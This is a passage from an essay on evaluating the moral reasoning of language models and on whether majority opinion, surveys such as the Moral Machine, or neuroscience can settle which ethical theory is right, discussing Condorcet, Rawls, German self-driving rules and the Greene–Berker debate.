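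A researcher could test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer by editing them. If a model writes that five lives outweigh one and then saves the five, the researcher can delete that sentence, or change it to say that numbers don't matter, and let the model continue from there. The sentence helped to produce the answer if the answer changes, and probably made no difference if the answer stays the same every time. A change would be evidence that the model is guided by the number of lives, but it would take many more tests to show that it is guided by utilitarianism, because most theories allow numbers to matter.

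Such tests have been rare in work on morality. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one examined verdicts and 33 asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

### What else to evaluate

Snoswell and colleagues argue for looking beyond verdicts because reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, which leaves no agreed answer against which to mark a model. A majority vote doesn't help much, because of the problems with pooled judgements that List and Pettit identified. Yet 52 of the 69 papers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues propose expecting models to be reasonable, as people expect of one another. A reasonable judge gives verdicts within an acceptable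 range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The judge must also accept those reasons as binding in other cases.

They also object that in nearly all the tests, someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. This is a particular problem for attributing theories. If the writer of a vignette mentions only that five people will die if the trolley continues, the writer has already picked out the fact a utilitarian would look for. A model given a long, messy record of events might have picked out a broken promise instead.

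They also propose more tests of steerability, which is how well a model can adopt different moral outlooks on request, within reasonable limits. Steerability would be useful in an adviser. But if a model argues skilfully as a utilitarian for one user and as a Kantian for the next, this shows that it understands both theories and doesn't reveal its default outlook.

### Contradictions and shifts

Several studies from 2026 have tried to measure consistency, which is easier to measure than the basis of a verdict. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, three small models released between 2023 and 2025. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario and each of three theories, they wrote three prompts meant to suggest the theory without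 naming it. They then used Gemini and human annotators to translate the responses into formal logic, and compared them in pairs.

They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate was for duty-based prompts in the dementia scenario, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, nine of 36 pairs (25%) conflicted under duty-based prompts. For utilitarian prompts, they give an average of 22%, but their figures for individual models imply seven of 36 (19%).

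Even the lower figures may be too high. One of the duty-based prompts asks whether it's right to lie to the mother, and another asks the different question of whether it's right to tell her the truth. Llama replied to both that the matter was complex. The researchers found a conflict because one reply made the answer depend on motivations and consequences, while the other said that a person ought to weigh honesty against harm. A thoughtful person could say both, so the method counts a difference in emphasis as a contradiction.

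Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for shifts between ethical theories within a single response. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B worked through each of 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model divided 100 points for each step among Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two kinds of social contract theory. The theory with the most points changed in 55–58% of transitions between steps and stayed the same throughout only 16–18% of responses.

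A small change in emphasis could change which theory led, because the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. Some of the shifts may also come from the instructions. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the instructions were to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and the researchers accept that this may have led them to weigh harms and benefits.

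To check the scoring, people divided points among the theories for some of the same steps. The average cosine similarity between their scores and the model's was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. This is limited evidence of agreement, because giving every theory the same score can produce a similarity that high. If the model divides its points 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5, someone who gives every theory 20 points without reading the text gets a similarity of 0.89.

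A response can mention duties, intentions and consequences while following a single theory. A utilitarian doctor might begin with her promise of confidentiality, consider what the patient expected, and end by asking which choice does the most good. The scoring would probably record two or three theories, even though utilitarianism alone could explain why she considered each point.

Huang and colleagues also found that models matched the expected answers less often when they had to use a single theory. In a smaller test of six OpenAI models, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. The researchers infer that combining theories helps. But the lower figure is an average over all five theories, so one of them could still have worked well. And if the expected answers reflect common sense, which draws on several kinds of consideration, a mixture of theories has an obvious advantage.

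### Changing the circumstances

A model should sometimes change its answer when the circumstances change, but not when the question is only reworded. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. They made the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent. These changes were meant to keep the available acts and main outcomes the same. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, with reasoning switched off, although switching it on made little difference.

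All three changes made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The increase was about as large for models that usually kept to the rules as for the others. So a model's answers can match deontology in most of the original dilemmas without following the rules strictly.

These shifts are useful evidence because theories differ on which of them are justified. Someone who thinks the rule is absolute should ignore all three changes. A utilitarian should ignore the change from strangers to relatives, except where it affects someone's well-being. She might respond to the other two if she learns something new from them, for instance that the victims are suffering more than she had assumed. The models' average response to relatives therefore counts against both theories. A pluralist theory that includes special duties to family fits better, though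 it gives no reason to be moved by vivid writing as such.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a difference between models and people that looks much more like a principle. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cases where two patients needed the same kidney and one of them had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs. People and models agreed that patients were responsible for such behaviour, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9% of answers from configurations with reasoning and 25% from those without. Most configurations nearly always chose at random.

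Blaming the patient but choosing at random is consistent, since one can blame a smoker for smoking and still think that hospitals shouldn't punish him for it. The models also rated allocation based on behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, whereas people's ratings averaged 3.9. The preference for chance persisted when the researchers reworded the random option, asked about the allocation on its own, or replaced the kidney with treatment for lung cancer. Most of the written reasoning they examined from models that blamed the patient but chose at random acknowledged his responsibility but disregarded it for the sake of fairness.

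Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a stable commitment to equal treatment, which they associate with contractualism or egalitarianism. The stability is impressive, but it is less clear that the model follows either theory. The patients differed only in behaviour that did not affect the medical benefit, so a utilitarian who ignored effects on other people's habits would be indifferent between them and could also toss a coin. The ratings of unfairness fit egalitarianism better, but they could also come from training that discourages anything resembling discrimination.

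A third version of the case, about a hip replacement, helps to separate these explanations. Smoking makes recovery from this operation more difficult, so a utilitarian has a reason to prefer the non-smoker. Claude Haiku without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of these trials, but chose at random in every kidney and lung trial. DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning went from 33% to 73%. Outcomes therefore seem to affect these two models' choices, but the average over all configurations was only 23%, and the difference from the other treatments wasn't statistically significant. Most of the models apparently still chose at random even when one patient was likely to benefit more.

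### Judges who change their minds

One view is that an unstable pattern of verdicts doesn't reflect any theory. A theory gives one verdict per case, so a model whose verdict depends on whether the question begins with "Should I" isn't following one. Nokhiz and colleagues similarly say that alignment becomes a moving target if a system can't consistently reproduce its own commitments.

Human judges are unstable too. People's verdicts on Loop depend on which case they read before it. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas, and people's answers shifted by 8 to 12 percentage points between versions of a dilemma, about as much as the models' did. People responded most to relatives and least to explicit benefits, while most models responded most to explicit benefits. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so these shifts are differences between groups and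 don't show how often any one person would give conflicting answers.

It is fair to hold models and people to the same standard, but that doesn't support calling a model utilitarian, because few ordinary people follow utilitarianism consistently either. If unstable judgements count against calling a model utilitarian, they also count against calling a person utilitarian, and much of the evidence from sacrificial dilemmas suggests that they should.

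What a model's answers vary with matters more than how much they vary, but both positions treat instability as a single quantity. Three models could each give the utilitarian answer 80% of the time, and so get the same consistency score, for different reasons. The first makes mistakes at random. The second refuses to answer when a question asks for personal advice. The third gives a different answer when the victim is a relative of the agent. The first model can still be following utilitarianism, just as someone who sometimes makes mistakes in addition can still be adding. The second model's refusals suggest a separate habit that sometimes prevents it from answering. The third model's exceptions are systematic and moral, so it probably follows a theory that allows partiality towards relatives but usually agrees with utilitarianism.

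A person who notices that two of her verdicts conflict can withdraw one and remember that decision later, but a model usually has no record of earlier conversations. Sauter and Schirmer deliberately presented each dilemma in a separate session. Within a conversation, models may change their judgements too easily when challenged. When Huang and colleagues challenged 40 responses from Llama and Qwen with persuasive messages, the models reported changing their judgement in 68% of trials even where their reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88% where it had shifted a great deal.

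A model that changes its answer after an appeal to authority hasn't necessarily changed any principle. The test of revision that separated Paul from Nina would also work here, within a single conversation. If the model had accepted that a patient's past behaviour should affect who gets a kidney, it ought to reconsider the lung cancer case too.

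## Does the judgement of the majority bear on which theory is right?

Suppose researchers solved these problems of attribution and showed that most people accept utilitarianism and that it guides their judgements. Someone might then argue:

- *Premise*: Most people accept utilitarianism.
- *Conclusion*: We ought to act on utilitarianism.

The fact that most people accept a moral theory doesn't imply that we ought to act on it. If most people in a country believed that wives must obey their husbands, the same inference would show that wives must obey. To make the inference valid, one has to add a premise such as "If most people accept a moral theory, we ought to act on it."

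### The gap between is and ought

David Hume observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality would begin with statements about what is the case and suddenly move to what ought to be the case, without explaining the step.

G. E. Moore's open-question argument, from 1903, is often confused with Hume's point. Moore asked whether goodness could be the same thing as a natural property, such as being pleasant. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant experience is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question seems sensible, so Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Many philosophers reject his argument, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it is. Hume's point holds even if Moore was wrong. If being right were the same thing as having majority approval, anyone inferring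 one from the other would still have to defend that identity as the missing premise.

Kim and colleagues direct the objection at AI systems that take their values from data about people. They call the mistake the "naturalistic fallacy", Moore's term, but they mean Hume's point that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Designers could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users, copied their racist and misogynistic remarks until Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle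 people. Designers can choose better-behaved people for machines to learn from, but then they rely on their own principles to decide who those people are.

Kim and colleagues still see a use for surveys in establishing the facts to which a principle applies. In one example, an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip because it saves time. According to their principle of generalisation, an agent's reasons must still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. The plan fails this test if other drivers would ignore sirens that ambulances used all the time, and a survey of drivers could provide evidence of whether they would. Opinions matter to utilitarians in a similar way, since pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is more dangerous where other drivers don't expect it. Such surveys help to work out what a theory implies, but not which theory to choose.

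The examples of cheating and slavery refute the premise that we ought always to follow the majority, but not the weaker premise that a majority's acceptance of a theory is some evidence for it. A few wrong readings don't make a thermometer useless, but its readings are evidence only because they usually match the temperature. Similarly, we would need a reason to think that majorities are usually right about morality.

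### Are majorities reliable?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave a possible reason in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns majority votes on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote independently and that each has the same probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

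$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If $p$ is below 0.5, it approaches 0.

| Voters | Majority is right if $p = 0.55$ | Majority is right if $p = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 101 voters, a small difference in individual accuracy turns a very reliable majority into a very unreliable one. With the millions who visited the Moral Machine, the majority would be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

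People's moral judgements are rarely independent, because people learn their moral views from the same parents, schools and churches. Suppose the 101 voters belong to five groups of about 20, and everyone in a group copies its leader. If each leader is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right only 59% of the time, because there are only five independent opinions.

The voters may also have read the same misleading description of a case. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between independence and competence. For example, each person might have a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on the 80% of moral questions that are straightforward, but only a 0.35 chance on the 20% that are misleading. Each person would then be right 55% of the time on average. If people answer any given question independently, the majority in a group of 101 would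 be right about 78% of the time. In a group of millions, the majority would be right about 80% of the time, because it would get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's conclusion that larger groups can be more reliable, although the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions.

Establishing that people are competent is even harder. We can test someone's arithmetic by checking their sums, but we have no agreed list of moral truths for checking their moral verdicts. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for a system that learned from professional ethicists' intuitions. We can't test whether ethicists usually judge correctly until we know which principles are correct, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need their intuitions.

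Incompetence is sometimes easier to detect. Suppose 60% of people say a sacrifice is permissible when they read the case first, but only 45% say so when they read it after another case. If the order makes no moral difference, one of the two majorities must be wrong, whichever answer is correct.

Even a reliable majority would be better evidence of which verdicts are right than of which theory is right. If the majority is right that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, act utilitarianism is false, but that doesn't settle which of the theories that forbid pushing him is right. A majority can also contradict itself on connected questions, as the three judges did, and then at least one of its answers is wrong.

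### Considered judgements as data

Scientists test theories against observations, and they don't usually choose between theories by taking a vote. W. D. Ross thought moral convictions play a role in ethics similar to that of observations in science, although he meant the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people".

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against the considered judgements of competent judges. He defined competent judges as people who have at least average intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, are open-minded and aware of their own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He counted only some of their judgements as *considered*. The judge must not face punishment for the judgement or stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict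 of interests, and the judge must have examined the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of the judgement, and other competent judges must have reached the same conclusion in similar cases. The judge must also not have reached it by consciously applying a moral principle, since it would then be useless for testing that principle.

The next step is to look for principles that would lead anyone applying them to the same judgements. Rawls added that the principles should also seem reasonable to competent judges on reflection, and should sometimes persuade them to give up a considered judgement. Without these requirements, his method would only describe how competent judges think.

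In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the goal of this process *reflective equilibrium*. Mara, for example, thinks that a parent may save their own child before two strangers, but she also finds plausible the principle that everyone's well-being matters equally. She could give up the judgement, give up the principle, or restrict the principle to governments and hospitals. She would then check the result against her other convictions and revise until they all fit together. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she would also consider rival theories, the arguments for them and relevant facts about psychology.

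Survey answers meet some of Rawls's conditions. Visitors to the Moral Machine had nothing to gain from their choices, and most of them probably didn't apply a theory. But all the cases were imaginary, and visitors couldn't investigate the facts or hear from the people involved. Visitors also weren't asked how certain they were or whether they would give the same answer a month later. Counting only the judgements that meet these conditions can change which view is more common. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents accept a sacrifice and 40 reject it, but only 25 of the 60 feel certain and give the same answer a month later, compared with 30 of the 40. Most of the certain and stable judgements are then against the sacrifice.

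Researchers could ask these further questions, and the answers would be much better data for moral theory, but the majority's answer still wouldn't decide which theory is right. If Mara learns that most people disagree with her about parents, she has a reason to check again whether she has missed something. But if she examines their arguments and finds them weak, the method allows her to keep her judgement.

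Critics of reflective equilibrium object that someone who begins with prejudices may end with a consistent set of prejudices. Requiring judges to be informed and impartial reduces this danger, but it also adds moral assumptions about what counts as impartiality.

### The authority of a vote

People sometimes have a reason to go along with a majority they believe is mistaken. If a town votes to build a library instead of a swimming pool, those who wanted the pool should usually accept the decision because the vote makes it legitimate. But the vote doesn't make it correct, so they needn't change their minds about which would have been better. Legitimacy also differs from truth in that two countries can legitimately pass opposite laws on the same question, whereas two contradictory moral theories can't both be true.

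The rules for self-driving cars in Germany illustrate the difference. They appear in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by the German transport minister. The commission included a former constitutional judge, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. According to TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, its fourteen members worked on the subject for ten months. The ninth rule strictly prohibits cars from using personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, to decide whom to hit in an unavoidable accident.

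Sołoducha (2022) points out in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* that this rule conflicts with the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors, who favoured the young and, to a lesser extent, women. The commission held that protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian considerations, and didn't base the rule on a poll. It also cited a 2006 judgment on aviation security in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments.

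The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciled these by looking at the situation before anyone knows who the victims will be. If six people don't yet know which of them will be in a group of five, a car that spares the larger group reduces each person's risk of dying from five in six to one in six. The commission compared this to vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. A rule that favoured the young, by contrast, would transfer risk to the old. People who are already old when such a rule begins would not benefit from it, even if everyone else would over a lifetime. The members couldn't reach a consensus about cars that can only choose which of several endangered people to save, and recommended further study.

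The report came from fourteen people chosen by a minister rather than elected, so it had little democratic authority of its own. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes how it helped prepare the way for the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The act, as quoted by Sesing (2021), forbids the car's system to weight lives by personal characteristics when an accident will unavoidably endanger one human life or another.

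A German engineer who thinks that cars should save as many years of life as possible therefore has a good reason not to program them that way. She can obey the law and still argue that it is wrong. The same would be true of a Kantian engineer if parliament had passed a law favouring the young. But a majority vote doesn't always create a reason to obey, since a majority may vote to violate a minority's basic rights.

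### If morality depends on attitudes

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a group's attitudes or norms. If they are right, a survey of the relevant group could be direct evidence of what its members ought to do. The survey couldn't show that relativism itself is true, even if it found disagreement, because people also disagree about things that don't depend on their attitudes, such as the age of the Earth. Moore's argument counts against some versions of relativism, since "my society approves of it, but is it right?" seems a sensible question.

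A relativist also has to say whose attitudes count. Sołoducha suggests designing autonomous machines to follow the preferences of different cultural clusters. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Sołoducha thinks one set of values for everybody would ignore the differences between the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, such as the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for sparing the young.

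Clusters of countries are convenient for engineers, but it is unclear why they should determine what is right. Suppose a Japanese tourist's car in Colombia has to hit either a child or an old man. The relevant attitudes could be those of the tourist, the two pedestrians, most Colombians or most of the world. These people also belong to families, professions and perhaps religions. An algorithm that sorts countries into clusters can't determine which of these groups has moral authority over them.

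People's preferences may also conflict with the norms they live under. If German visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young, a relativist would have to decide whether their answers or German law set the moral standard. Some visitors may even have preferred to save the child while believing that a car manufacturer has no right to make that choice.

If the majority's actual attitudes determined what is right, the first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken until enough others agreed with them. A relativist can avoid this by appealing to the attitudes that people would have if they were informed and had thought carefully. A survey of their present attitudes is then only indirect evidence of what is right, and it needs the same improvements as it would if it were used in reflective equilibrium.

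### Discrediting a theory by its origins

Psychological evidence could also count against a theory. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer accept that people often reject utilitarian conclusions, but they think the way people form these judgements is a reason not to trust them. Their argument relies on Greene's dual-process theory, which links deontological judgements to emotion and consequentialist ones to controlled reasoning.

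Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, considers three tempting versions of the argument and finds them all weak. The simplest is that deontological intuitions are emotional and therefore unreliable, but many philosophers think that emotions help people recognise what matters. The second is that emotions are mental shortcuts, but we can't tell that a shortcut leads to the wrong answer unless we already know the right one. The third is that deontological intuitions evolved to deal with violence in small groups, but the abilities to compare consequences and do mathematics also have evolutionary histories.

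Berker thinks that Greene and Singer's main argument is better:

- The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
- Whether a harm is personal in this sense makes no moral difference.
- So deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, and we shouldn't trust them.

Singer asks why it would matter morally whether someone is killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. The argument doesn't derive an ought from an is, because its second premise is normative. Greene and Singer both acknowledge that brain scans can't establish that premise.

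Berker's main objection is that the brain scans add nothing to the argument. It is just as plausible if we delete the word "emotional", because it depends entirely on claims about which features of a case people respond to and which of those features matter. He also argues that the comparison is one-sided. A deontologist can say that consequentialist intuitions ignore something important, such as the fact that the five people's gain doesn't compensate the one who dies, which leaves the old dispute about what matters unresolved.

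Greene defended himself in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he described as a work in progress, and in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014). Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* summarises his later position. Greene compares intuition to a camera's automatic mode and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode, and argues that automatic responses are especially likely to mislead us in certain areas. He thinks this is a reason to have less confidence in deontological theories. But a Kantian or a contractualist can also reason slowly and carefully, so advice to use manual mode doesn't favour utilitarianism unless careful reasoning leads to it.

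Berker seems right about brain scans, but his objection is weaker against psychology in general. People often don't know which features of a case influence them, and experiments can help identify them. If an experiment showed that people's verdicts depended on a victim's race, for instance, that finding and the obvious premise that race is morally irrelevant would together discredit the verdicts. Berker allows that neuroscience can suggest where to look for such features.

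### What the brain studies compared

Anyone arguing against deontological intuitions also has to identify them correctly. Greene defines consequentialist and deontological judgements by different standards. He calls a judgement characteristically consequentialist if basic consequentialist principles easily justify it, but characteristically deontological if it favours a conclusion typical of deontology. So the judgement that one may divert the trolley counts as consequentialist, although most deontologists agree with it.

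The brain studies compared "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent seriously injures a particular person other than by redirecting an existing threat, with "impersonal" ones. Frances Kamm's Lazy Susan case shows that this distinction doesn't match the definitions above. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable moves them to safety but crushes a bystander. The harm is personal by the researchers' criteria, yet Kamm, a prominent deontologist, thinks that pushing the turntable is permissible. Greene has since accepted that the criteria don't work.

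Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the 41 dilemmas, and a majority thought that only 15 presented a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option. Mislabelled dilemmas also affected the reaction times. People took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of the act in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to reject it, which seemed to show that approval required overcoming an emotion. But the average included cases in which almost everyone quickly rejected the act, such as an architect murdering a boss who makes everyone miserable. When Greene and his colleagues excluded such cases, they found no reliable difference.

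Later experiments suggested that people are particularly reluctant to harm someone with their own muscles. Berker objects that participants who refused to assume the plan was certain to save the five were also more likely to judge it unacceptable. Their doubts would be a good consequentialist reason to reject the plan, so some of the verdicts classified as deontological may have come from thinking about outcomes.

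Even if the reluctance came entirely from muscular force, discrediting it would do little to weaken the case for deontology. A Kantian who thinks that one mustn't use the man on the footbridge as a means would object just as much to dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Her views about lying and promises would also be unaffected. Trusting people's verdicts in Switch wouldn't much strengthen the case for utilitarianism either, because most of its rivals support the same verdicts.

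Greene has suggested that "deontology" really refers to the judgements of the emotional system, even though philosophers think it refers to a moral theory. That would make the label accurate by definition. Berker compares this suggestion to claiming that "Goldbach's conjecture", the name of a famous unproved statement about numbers, really refers to digestion. If Greene uses the word this way, he may be able to discredit deontology, but he would still need separate arguments against Kant's and Scanlon's theories.
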